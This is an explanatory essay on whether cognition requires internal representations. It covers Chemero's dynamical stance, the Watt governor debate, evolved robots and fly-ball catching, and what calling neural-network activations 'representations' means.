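# Radical embodied cognition and representationalism: whether minds need internal representations, and what follows for reading neural networks

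## What does it mean to say that a mind or a network represents something?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an inner state that stands for something else and that a system uses as standing for it. A rat that has learned a maze may carry a pattern of brain activity that stands for the place where the food is, and a person planning tomorrow's journey has something in her head that stands for a train she cannot see. Representationalists use such states to explain intelligent behaviour. Their opponents, including radical embodied cognitive scientists and enactivists, hold that much of cognition needs no representations, because an animal is in continuous contact with its surroundings and can adjust to them as it goes. The debate was long about animals, people and robots, but it now includes artificial neural networks, because researchers routinely call the numbers inside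 them "representations".

Researchers disagree about what else a state needs in order to count as a representation. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that there may be no concept of representation that all these fields, or even all the co-authors, could accept. Some cases are undisputed, though, such as a street map.

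### The example of a map

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates representation with a map of Toronto, whose parts are easier to tell apart because it lies outside anyone's head. The inked paper is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. The city is the target. The content is what a reader can learn, or mislearn, about the city from the ink, such as that Queen Street runs north of King Street. Two maps of Toronto can share a target but differ in content if one shows a footbridge that the other leaves out, and a phone screen can have the same content as the paper map even though it is a different vehicle. In a brain, the vehicle would be something like a firing pattern.

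Correlation comes much cheaper than representation. Smoke correlates with fire, and anyone who sees smoke can be more confident that something is burning. Information theory puts a number on this, the mutual information of two variables:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The difference between them is zero if X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but hardly anyone would claim that a fire represents its smoke. The Toronto map also carries information about things it does not represent, such as Yetman's example of the type of ink available at the factory that printed it.

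The map represents the streets because of how it is used. A traveller follows the pattern of lines, turning where the map shows a turn. If she could only use the sheet to mop up spilled milk, it would carry the same information but would not guide anyone. The use need not be successful, at least on Yetman's account. Someone who lines up the map's north with south will reliably get lost because of the map.

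A map can also be wrong. If it shows a bridge that the city demolished last year, it misrepresents the crossing and misleads a driver who trusts it. A coffee stain over the same spot would instead leave the map with no content about the crossing, true or false. Smoke can't be wrong in the way a map can, because when a gas flame burns cleanly, the absence of smoke doesn't misrepresent anything.

Error is harder to tell apart from mere failure inside a head, and correlation alone is not enough to do it. Baker and colleagues consider someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet her visual states depend on the positions of objects as closely as before, only by a different rule, so a measure of correlation would not detect an error.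 They also consider an electric outlet that looks like a face. Suppose the same brain activity occurs for outlets and for faces. Judged by correlation, this activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct both times. It is an error about the outlet only if the activity has the function of picking out faces. If the activity does not occur when a face goes by in the dark, that may not be an error, unless the rest of the brain treats the lack of activity as a sign that nobody is there. Philosophers' theories of content are largely attempts to explain how a physical state could get such a function.

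A person can also use a map at a distance, for example by studying Toronto's streets from another continent. Philosophers call a representation decouplable if it can function, at least sometimes, without constant causal contact with its target. Some philosophers require this of every representation and others don't, which makes a large difference to what counts as one.

### Systems that change over time

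Opponents of inner representations usually explain behaviour with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change. A radiator can illustrate its vocabulary. Many radiators have a valve containing wax, which expands and closes the valve as the room warms, then shrinks and opens it as the room cools.

The state of a system is the set of changing quantities that, together with the rules of change, fix what happens next. Here it consists of the room temperature T and the valve opening v, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The parameters are quantities that shape the change but hold still meanwhile, such as the dial setting S, the outdoor temperature O, and the constants a, b, c and τ below. Within the valve's range, two equations give the rates of change:

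dT/dt = a·v − b·(T − O)

dv/dt = (c·(S − T) − v) / τ

In the first equation, the room gains heat in proportion to the valve opening, v, and loses it in proportion to how much its temperature, T, exceeds that of the air outside. In the second, the valve moves, with a lag τ, towards an opening that depends on how far T is below the dial setting. T and v each appear in the other's equation, so the room and the valve are coupled, which means the state of each continuously affects how the other changes.

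An equilibrium is a state in which all the rates are zero. Suppose a fully open radiator warms the room by 6 degrees an hour (a = 6), b = 0.2, c = 0.5, the dial is set to 21 degrees and it is 5 degrees outside. The equilibrium is then a room at 20 degrees with the valve half open, where the radiator supplies 3 degrees an hour and the walls lose 3. This equilibrium is also an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from other starting points. The room ends up at 20 degrees whether it began at 12 or at 25. Turning the dial to 24 changes a parameter and shifts the attractor to about 22.8 degrees. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an equilibrium that is not an attractor, and an attractor can also be a repeating cycle, like the steady swing of a clock's pendulum.

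The two equations describe the system without using the idea of representation. Someone could add that the volume of the wax represents the temperature of the room, and much of the dispute is about what that addition would explain. Anthony Chemero, the leading advocate of the radical view, acknowledges that the mathematics is compatible with both views. Researchers who believe in inner representations use the same equations.

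### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. This list is a vector, and a vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers can speak of distances and directions among activations. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) therefore looks for reference to the world in the activations, which it treats as temporary states of a computation, and regards the weights as the more permanent store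 of what the network has learned.

A language model is a network of this kind for text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. Each layer then recomputes the vector at each position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

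If a neural network has representations, their vehicles might be single units or, as many researchers now suppose, directions in the space of activations. Their content might be that the input is in French, or that its tone is positive. Researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this confuses the question of what a model represents with the question of which part of it does the representing.

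### Who holds what

According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the classical view is that perception turns sensory input into an internal map, which the system can use to reason and act even when the things themselves are absent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its strictest form in his language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists of operations on inner symbols that combine by grammatical rules, much as words combine into sentences. On this hypothesis, someone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, because the second thought uses the same symbols in a different order.

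The philosopher Andy Clark named the opposite view in 1997, in order to reject it. His "Thesis of Radical Embodied Cognition", quoted in Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, begins: "Structured, symbolic, representational and computational views of cognition are mistaken." It then recommends "noncomputational and nonrepresentational ideas and explanatory schemes" for studying embodied cognition, meaning cognition that depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. The thesis combines several denials, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

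Clark doubts that intelligence rests on "explicit, language-like data structures" (a phrase from his 1997 book, quoted in Hooker's review *Being There*), but he keeps representations for some tasks. His test case in *Embodiment*, the long version of a 1999 paper, is a sunflower that follows the sun across the sky. Its states vary with the sun's position, and that is their evolutionary purpose, yet Clark sees nothing cognitive in it, partly because the plant tracks the sun only while the sun is there. He thinks cognition plausibly begins with the capacity to reason about what is absent. He calls problems that involve distant, abstract or non-existent things "representation-hungry", and guesses that researchers will find inner models there, though perhaps unfamiliar ones, geared to action and spread out over time. He says that the evidence on the harder tasks was not yet in.

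Chemero adopted the label that Clark had coined for his opponents. His *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) defines the programme as the study of perception, cognition and action as necessarily embodied, "using explanatory tools that do not posit mental representations". He traces it to the psychologist William James through James Gibson's ecological psychology, which looks in the light reaching a moving animal for the information that guides action. According to the blog post *Chemero (2009), Chapter 2* (2011), he counts Clark among the representationalists because action-oriented inner representations are still representations. Chemero also believes representational views of embodied cognition are mistaken but, as Raleigh notes, he declines to argue for that directly. He would rather show that the alternative tools work and settle the question by experiment.

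Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin radicalise enactivism, a tradition that goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011), Varela, Thompson and Rosch held that an organism's experienced world arises through its bodily engagement with its surroundings. Hutto and Myin argue that the very idea of content in neural mechanisms is a confusion. They deny content only to "basic" minds. In their view, language users do have thoughts that can be true or false, because a community with public symbols and shared norms makes such thoughts possible. Raleigh thinks that their arguments fail to establish a confusion and that enactivists should settle for the weaker claim that explanations in psychology do not have to mention representations. The weaker claim seems the better starting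 point, since researchers can check it one ability at a time.

Teed Rockwell takes a middle position. He keeps representations but holds that much of what brains do with them is continuous and analog, more like the height of the liquid in a thermometer than the numeral on a digital display. If he is right, showing that brains don't use Fodor's inner sentences would not be enough to show that they don't use representations.

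### The word in machine learning

Machine learning adopted the word "representation" and made it central. In an influential 2015 paper, Yann LeCun and his co-authors described deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) quotes this definition and illustrates it with an image classifier whose early layers may come to detect edges while later ones respond to parts of objects.

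In this usage, almost everything inside a network counts as a representation. The most permissive sense that Baker and colleagues describe, which they find fairly common in machine learning, includes any non-constant function of the data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. The philosopher William Ramsey has complained, in a passage that Yetman quotes, that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If the word means only this, networks trivially have representations, and finding them is worth little. Williams and colleagues suspect that engineers mean more than this, and chose the word because they assumed that activations encode information the network can use.

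Landau and Keren accept the engineering sense of "representation" within engineering, but they worry when someone uses it to support a larger claim, such as that models increasingly capture the structure of reality. They describe a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. If an image classifier did this, an engineer would simply log a wrong label. But the wrong label doesn't show whether the network misrepresented a horse as a dog or had an inner state that never stood for dogs in particular. The two papers differ on how far current networks meet the philosophers' stricter standard for representation. Yetman argues that representations, in a sense that matters to cognitive science, at least partly produce the behaviour of language models, while Landau and Keren hold that current claims about what large models represent have yet to meet the philosophers' standard.

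## What is Chemero's argument that cognition can be explained without representations?

Anthony Chemero concedes more to representationalists than most of their opponents do. Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, complained that arguments against representations "often suffer from a lack of attention to detail". He adopted a definition of representation loose enough to include part of a steam engine. He then argued that an engineer can explain the engine without mentioning representations, and that psychologists might be able to explain minds the same way. His argument is about what explanations need, whereas Hutto and Myin attack the idea of content itself. He develops it in chapters 3 and 4 of his 2009 book.

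### A definition that is easy to satisfy

People who argue against representations often hear that they have attacked something nobody believes in. In *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post on the relevant chapter, one of Chemero's sympathetic readers complains that the concept is "a moving target". Chemero therefore looked for a minimal definition that most representationalists could accept, and he settled on one derived from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A feature of a system is a representation if it meets three conditions:

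- It stands between a producer and a consumer, two parts that design or evolution has fitted to each other.
- Its function is to adapt the consumer to some aspect of the surroundings, so that the system behaves appropriately towards that aspect. It keeps this function even on occasions when the aspect is not really there.
- It belongs to a family of states, each with the function of adapting the consumer to a different, corresponding state of the surroundings.

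A car's fuel gauge meets all three conditions. A float in the tank moves the needle, and the driver uses the needle to decide when to stop for petrol. The needle's function is to fit her decisions to the level in the tank. It still has that function if the float sticks and she runs out of petrol as a result. Other positions of the needle correspond to other levels. The definition doesn't require symbols, grammar or awareness, and the consumer could be a circuit that switches on a warning light instead of a driver.

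Chemero uses causes to specify how independent of its target such a state has to be. A state is in constant causal contact with its target if the target is causing the state whenever the state is present. A decouplable state can sometimes be present without that contact. A target is absent if it has no local causal effects while the state is present. A state can lose causal contact with its target without the target being absent. If a tennis player blinks as the ball approaches, the ball briefly stops causing her visual state, but it isn't absent, because it still reflects light onto her eyelids. If she thinks about the ball on the way home, it is absent.

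Some philosophers set a stricter standard. Brian Cantwell Smith requires that a representation be able to separate entirely from its target. In his example, a frog that needs continuous contact with a fly to follow its position is doing what Smith calls "effective tracking". The frog achieves "registration", his term for real representation, only if it can keep track of the fly's position while the fly is out of sight. Rick Grush ties representation to emulators, inner models that compute something's next state from its current one. For instance, a person's arm may move too fast for her brain to wait for feedback from it, so the brain could use a model of the arm instead.

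Chemero chose neither of these as his target. Smith's standard would exclude many states that psychologists want to call representations. When Chemero compared the kinds of coupled oscillators that could implement each account, Smith's required a hybrid kind that is not very biologically plausible. He thought emulators were already close to the traditional view. Grush had also designed the idea for parts of the agent, such as arms, which leaves open how a state comes to have content about the outside world.

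The weak definition also helps Chemero's argument strategically. If an explanation can do without representations in this sense, it can also do without the more demanding kinds, which must meet further conditions, so nobody can escape his conclusion by saying that they meant something more modest. But the definition also makes representations very hard to avoid, as his own favourite example illustrates.

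### The governor and its equation

The example comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who asked in a 1995 paper what cognition might be if it is not computation. He proposed replacing the digital computer as the standard picture of a mind with a device James Watt adapted from windmills to control steam engines.

Factories needed engines that ran at a constant speed, but an engine slows down when workers connect more machines and speeds up when they disconnect them. Watt connected the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle that had two hinged arms with a heavy metal ball on the end of each. As the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards, raising the arms. The arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

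Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which would repeat a list of instructions. It would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure had to change, calculate the necessary adjustment of the valve and make it. A device like this would plainly use representations, such as a stored number for the current speed. Watt's governor does the same job with no list of steps and no stored numbers. One equation describes how its arms move:

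d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the engine's speed in radians per second (one full turn is about 6.3 radians). The gearing constant n sets how fast the spindle turns for a given engine speed, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r measures friction at the hinges. The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is gravity pulling the arms back towards the vertical, and the last is the friction that stops the arms from swinging for ever.

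To find where the arms settle at a steady engine speed, set the acceleration and the velocity of the angle to zero. The friction term drops out, leaving:

sin θ × ((nω)² cos θ − g/l) = 0

One solution is sin θ = 0, with the arms hanging straight down. The other makes the bracket zero:

cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)

If the arms are 0.3 metres long and the spindle turns exactly as fast as the engine (n = 1), then at 7 radians per second cos θ is 9.81 / (0.3 × 49), or about 0.67, and the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second they settle at about 59 degrees. A cosine can't be greater than 1, so the formula has no solution below about 5.7 radians per second. At those speeds the arms hang straight down, so their angle carries no information about whether the engine is turning slowly or has stopped. Above 5.7 radians per second, hanging straight down is still an equilibrium, but an unstable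 one, so the slightest disturbance sends the arms outwards.

The equation treats ω as given, although in a working engine ω depends on the arms. Van Gelder therefore sketched a second equation, in which the change in engine speed depends on the setting of the valve. Since the arms set the valve, the governor and the engine are coupled, meaning that θ and ω each affect how the other changes.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

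Van Gelder accepted the usual idea that a representation stands in for something else, but denied that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the speed of the engine. He called the intuition that the angle represents the speed, and that the governor works because it does, "quite attractive" but misleading. William Bechtel examined van Gelder's arguments one at a time in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

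Van Gelder observed that people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations, which suggests that the idea has no explanatory use. Bechtel replied that an explanation can rely on one state standing in for another without using the word, and that van Gelder's own explanation does. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an arm angle, which can. In Bechtel's view, people don't mention that the angle stands in for the speed because the device is so simple that most of them see it at once, but it would be the first thing to point out to someone who didn't understand how the governor works.

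Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel accepts this, and his own account requires something that uses the representation, here the valve. But van Gelder doubted that the angle of the arms even correlates with the engine's speed. Except at equilibrium, the arms lag behind the engine while still moving the valve. If the engine jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second, the arms are still at 48 degrees for a moment, which is the right angle for the old speed. Bechtel saw no problem with this lag, because a representation can be wrong, and one that takes several steps to produce will often be a little out of date.

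Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the idea of representation to capture. Bechtel answered that a state can stand in for something it also helps to change. This seems right, since an opinion poll can influence an election and still be about that election. Mutual influence is a good reason to use coupled equations, but it doesn't rule out one variable standing in for the other.

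In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who opposed representations and had written about van Gelder's argument "in very favorable terms" admitted that Bechtel's reply might have shown part of it to be wrong. In an introduction that Bechtel quotes, van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port had already conceded that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation", and that states, attractors and parameter settings could all serve as representations. They objected to rules that operate on symbols. Bechtel suspected that dynamicists had been objecting to such rules all along, and that much of their quarrel was therefore with one format of representation.

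Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, later made the more general claim that every control system must use representations, although he agreed with van Gelder that the governor is a better model of the mind than the digital computer. He argued that a controller needs internal states that carry information about the system it regulates, which engineers call the plant, or about whatever affects that system. Unlike Millikan, Bechtel judges whether a state is a representation only by what it does in the controller now, regardless of what evolution or a designer selected it for. The wax in a radiator valve would then represent the temperature of the room, and a great many other simple devices would have representations too.

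Chemero agrees with Bechtel that the governor's arm angle is a representation, because it meets Chemero's own definition. The angle stands between the engine and the valve, which Watt built to fit each other. Its function is to adapt the valve to the engine's speed, and it continues to move the valve even when it is out of date. Other angles correspond to other speeds. Smith's stricter standard would support van Gelder's view that the angle is not a representation, because the arms fall when the engine stops and the governor retains no trace of the earlier speed. But Chemero had decided not to rely on a definition that his opponents could reject.

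### From "there are none" to "we need none"

Chemero concluded that critics of representation had conflated two theses. The metaphysical thesis (his 2000 paper calls it "ontological") is that cognitive systems contain no representations. The epistemological thesis is that the best explanations of cognition don't have to mention any. He gives up the metaphysical thesis because, if a steam engine contains a representation under a widely accepted definition, there is little hope of showing that brains contain none. He defends the epistemological thesis, though in 2000 he said only that it "might, in the end, turn out to be true".

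Chemero argues that the governor's equations predict how its arms will move, even under conditions nobody has tried, such as longer arms or a heavier load. To say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, a scientist first needs to know what the arms do for the engine, which she learns by working out how the engine, arms and valve affect one another. By then she can predict the governor's behaviour from the dynamical account. The claim that the angle represents the speed may be true, but it doesn't let her predict anything new. Chemero calls such a claim a representational gloss and thinks a scientist may as well leave it out.

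Chemero calls the policy of explaining cognition without representations the "dynamical stance." The name echoes the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can often predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, without knowing its mechanism. For example, someone playing against a chess computer does well to assume that it wants to protect its queen. Like the intentional stance, the dynamical stance is worth taking only if it works.

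Two disturbances show what the representational gloss might add. If someone lifts the arms by hand while the engine is running at the right speed, the valve partly closes and the engine slows. A representationalist can explain that the arms misrepresented the speed, so the valve responded as it would to a fast engine. A dynamicist gets the same result by putting a larger value of θ into the equations. In the second case, the belt to the spindle slips, so that the spindle makes only seven turns for every eight of the engine. The arms now sit at 48 degrees when the engine is running at 8 radians per second. The valve therefore lets in as much steam as it should at 7, and the engine runs too fast. The equations give this result when n is lowered from 1 to 0.875.

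Chemero seems right that the gloss adds no predictions here, but it does help identify a fault. In the equations, 0.875 is as good a value of n as any other, while a mechanic who knows that the arms are there to indicate the speed knows that the belt needs mending. Chemero could reply that the standard of correctness comes from the factory owner, who wants a particular speed, and that the mechanic needs only the equations and the owner's wishes. Someone who thinks, as Millikan does, that functions are facts about the device itself would not accept that.

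Bechtel and Chemero disagree largely about what an explanation is. Some scientists explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the initial conditions, as one can derive the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature. Bechtel thinks that some dynamical models explain in this way. Biologists more often explain a system by taking it apart, finding out what each component does and showing how the components work together. The governor has three components, which work by different physical principles. Steam pressure turns the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Bechtel argues that the arms contribute by putting information about the speed into a form that the valve can use. He thinks this account complements the equations, so in his view the explanation that Chemero treats as complete is only partial.

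The representational description also covers more machines. Van Gelder's computational governor and Watt's have different equations, but both contain a state that stands in for the speed and adjusts the steam. A dynamicist might instead say that both use negative feedback, meaning that each pushes the speed back towards a set value. That is true, but it leaves out how each device picks up the speed.

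### Robots that evolved

The governor is not a cognitive system. Chemero says the dynamical stance is useful in cognitive science only if a large class of dynamical models can be understood without representations, and if these models include the best explanations of cognitive phenomena. He tries to support the first condition with robots whose control systems nobody designed. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes work of this kind at the University of Sussex, which used artificial evolution to produce robots that find their way by vision.

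In artificial evolution, a computer program generates a population of networks for controlling a robot, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The experimenters choose the task and the scoring but don't specify how the robot should solve the task. If a successful robot contained a map of its surroundings, it wouldn't be because the experimenters had assumed that robots need maps.

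Chemero discusses a robot that evolved to approach a target. Its controller is a small recurrent network, in which some connections loop back, so its present activity depends partly on its earlier activity. The analysis treats the network as one dynamical system and the robot's situation as another, described by two numbers, the robot's distance from the target point and how far clockwise it would have to turn to face it. What the robot sees depends on these numbers and affects the network. The network drives the motors, and the robot's movement then changes the numbers. When the researchers couple the two systems mathematically, the target is a point attractor, just as 20 degrees was for the room with the radiator.

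This robot also has representations under Chemero's definition. Its visual input nodes are the producers, the activity they cause in the intermediate nodes is the representation, and the nodes that drive the motors are the consumers. But he argues that nobody could have given this description before analysing the dynamics, and that the analysis had already characterised everything the robot could do.

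In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, Cliff and Noble, one of whom helped build the robots, noted that it is hard to identify representations inside evolved systems because there is no operational definition of representation, meaning one that would tell an experimenter what to measure. This supports Chemero to some extent, since a concept that experimenters don't know how to apply can't contribute much to their explanations. But it could also mean that they need better tests. Chemero's own definition doesn't solve this problem, because it is so easy to satisfy that finding a representation in a robot tells us little about how that robot differs from others.

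The robots are fair evidence that some dynamical models can do without the gloss, but weak evidence for the second condition, because approaching a target that is in view doesn't require an inner stand-in. Chemero treats the second condition as an empirical question, but a critic can still object to his choice of examples. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018), for instance, argues that opponents of representation give too much weight to intuitions about simple systems such as the governor. It suggests considering the MONIAC instead, a hydraulic computer in which water flowing between tanks models a national economy. An engineer could predict every water level from the laws of hydraulics without learning that one of the tanks stands for savings, but she wouldn't know why anyone had built the machine or what would count as a mistake in it.

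A dynamical description can also fit systems that do contain representations. Clark and Grush granted in 1999 that an emulator in the brain is itself a small dynamical system, and that one could describe it as nothing more. They thought the question was which description is more useful. So Chemero can't make his case just by showing that a dynamical account exists, since in principle one nearly always does. He has to show that it explains the behaviour at least as well as any rival, and one of his readers challenged him on this point.

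### The scanner and the printer

Suppose a scanner is connected to a printer, and together they copy pages. A researcher who takes the dynamical stance writes equations for how each copy depends on the original, including the loss of resolution. The equations predict the output well, but they don't describe how the machine works. The scanner turns the page into an image file and sends it to the printer by cable. That file is a representation of the page if anything is, so an account without it seems to omit the main thing.

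Defenders of Chemero replied that his second condition already covers this case, because the stance is worth taking only where dynamical models are the best explanations, and the scanner has a better one. Another reader pointed out that Chemero says much the same about engines. If a computer program regulated the engine and minds worked like that program, he would want to talk about representations.

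The reply is fair, but it leaves open how a researcher could tell that looking inside a system would give a better explanation. Before anyone opened the scanner, the equations relating page to copy would have looked complete. One way to tell is to change something inside. If she edits the image file after the scan, the printed page will differ from the original, and equations that mention only the original will predict it wrongly. The governor's equation passes the same test. It includes the arm angle as a variable, so it still predicts what happens after someone lifts the arms. The objection therefore works against models that leave out the inside of a system, but not against the models of the governor and the Sussex robot, which include it.

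A researcher could also write equations for the scanner's insides, down to the charge on each memory cell, and use them to predict the effect of editing the file. But the equations would be so long that she would probably want to summarise them by saying that a certain pattern of charges is a picture of the page. The governor's equation is only one line long, so describing its states as representations saves no effort. Chemero's conclusion looks strongest for systems that have few variables and stay in continuous contact with their targets. It is weaker where a state persists after its target has gone, as the file does when someone takes the page away, because the state is then needed to explain a response to something no longer there.

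### Nielsen's answer

Chemero challenged his opponents to say what is gained by calling part of a system a representation once there is a formal account of the system. K. S. Nielsen responded in 2010, using the governor as the example. Nielsen thought that a representational account could add something only if it was as detailed as the dynamical one, and the statement that "the angle represents the speed" is not that detailed.

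It is not quite true either, because of the lag. Bechtel had put the lag down to misrepresentation, but then the governor misrepresents the speed whenever the speed is changing, which is just when it has work to do. Nielsen found this odd in a device that engineers generally considered an optimal solution, since a lot of misrepresentation should leave a lot of room for improvement. (The governor was perhaps less than optimal. Bechtel's 2011 paper mentions that some governors caused troublesome oscillations, which engineers had to find ways around.)

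Nielsen's proposal, which Bechtel presents approvingly in his lecture slides *Representation 1*, is to solve the governor's equation for the engine speed:

ω = (1/n) √[ (d²θ/dt² + (g/l) sin θ + r (dθ/dt)) / (sin θ cos θ) ]

The speed now depends on the angle of the arms and its first and second derivatives, which are how fast the arms are moving and how quickly that motion is changing. At the instant the engine jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second, the arms are at rest at 48 degrees, and the angle alone would give a speed of 7. But the arms are already accelerating outwards at about 7.5 radians per second squared, and with that acceleration included, the formula gives 8. This removes the lag that could have been called misrepresentation. If the arms hang straight down, the formula gives zero divided by zero, as it should, because the speed could then be anything below 5.7 radians per second.

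Bechtel concludes in his slides that representations can be found, though they may be harder to detect than he had first thought. Nielsen is more conciliatory, concluding that if the representational account is a rearrangement of the dynamical one, the two are hard to see as rivals, and it would be better to speak of a dynamical account of the representational structure.

Chemero can point out that rearranging an equation adds no facts, so nobody can predict more about the governor from Nielsen's version than from van Gelder's. He can also point out that Nielsen needed the dynamical equation to find the representation, which is the order Chemero described. Still, the search for a representation identified which combination of quantities carries the speed exactly, which Chemero's account had not done. The angle, which everyone had been arguing about, is only part of that combination.

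A harder problem for Nielsen is that nothing in the governor uses that combination. The linkage sets the valve according to the angle of the arms and does not respond separately to their acceleration, so at the instant the speed jumps to 8, the valve is still where it should be for an engine running at 7. A mathematician could work out the new speed from the motion of the arms, but that information does not affect the valve's position at that instant. If a representation has to be something the system itself uses, Bechtel's candidate, the angle alone, is still the better one, though it is slightly out of date whenever the speed is changing.

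## How much behaviour have explanations without representations accounted for?

Chemero needs examples in which a dynamical account without representations is the best explanation of something people or animals do. The most developed examples concern running to catch a ball, moving two fingers in rhythm, and simulated creatures with a few neurons. Such accounts work well when an agent can see or feel what it is responding to, and much less well for memory and thought.

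### Catching a fly ball

To catch a high fly ball, a baseball fielder may have to run a long way and arrive just as the ball comes down. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) describes the standard explanation, in which the fielder predicts where the ball will land. She sees its initial speed, direction and angle, uses them in an inner simulation of the physics to work out the landing point, and runs there. The simulation would represent the ball's flight before most of it has happened.

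James Gibson's ecological psychology offers an alternative. Physical regularities tie patterns in the light, sound or other energy reaching an animal to things in its surroundings, and these patterns are called ecological information. An animal that can detect such a pattern doesn't need to infer what lies behind it, and Gibson called this direct perception. He thought that animals directly perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer, such as a gap wide enough to squeeze through. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* (2021) explains that, on this view, the perceiver looks for the relevant pattern and couples her movements to it.

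For a fly ball, the pattern is in the elevation angle γ, the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Suppose the ball starts at her eye level with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and ignore air resistance. After t seconds its height above eye level is ut − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to eye level at time T = 2u/g, so its height is also g t (T − t)/2. If she is standing where it will come down, it still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to travel. The tangent of the elevation angle is the height divided by that distance:

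tan γ = [g t (T − t) / 2] / [v (T − t)] = g t / (2v)

The remaining time cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate. If she stands anywhere else along the ball's path, the rate changes during the flight. The table gives the tangent for a ball that has a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second and lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres from the batter.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
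|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres (the ball will pass over her) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 80 metres (the landing point) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 90 metres (the ball will drop in front of her) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The physicist Seville Chapman suggested in 1968 that fielders exploit this. If the tangent grows faster and faster, the fielder should run back, and if its growth is slowing, she should run forward. If she keeps its growth steady, she will meet the ball without working out v, g or the landing point. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

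*The Optics and Actions of Catching Fly Balls* (Michaels and Oudejans, 1992) filmed people catching hand-thrown balls and found that they did cancel the optical acceleration until just before the catch. For balls that fly to one side, McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) added a rule about how fast the fielder turns to keep looking at the ball. Their simulated fielder followed both rules and took paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders. But a fielder who correctly predicts the landing point may take much the same path, so ordinary catches can't show which strategy people use.

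Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, tested fielders with virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. According to Brown University (2010), eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and chased the balls around a space 40 feet square. On some flights, the ball's vertical motion changed in mid-air. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the start of the flight would run to the wrong place, while one who was cancelling optical acceleration would adjust. The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation better than either predicting the landing point or a rival visual strategy, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image travels in a straight line. Warren concluded that fielders don't need "a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

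The experiment is good evidence against the view that a fielder predicts once and then runs, but weaker evidence against the view that she keeps revising her prediction. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) describes a simulated fielder with uncertain internal beliefs about the ball's position. Its runs satisfy Chapman's rule and the main rival rules, even though it neither measures nor represents the angles in them. People could therefore cancel optical acceleration without using it to guide their running.

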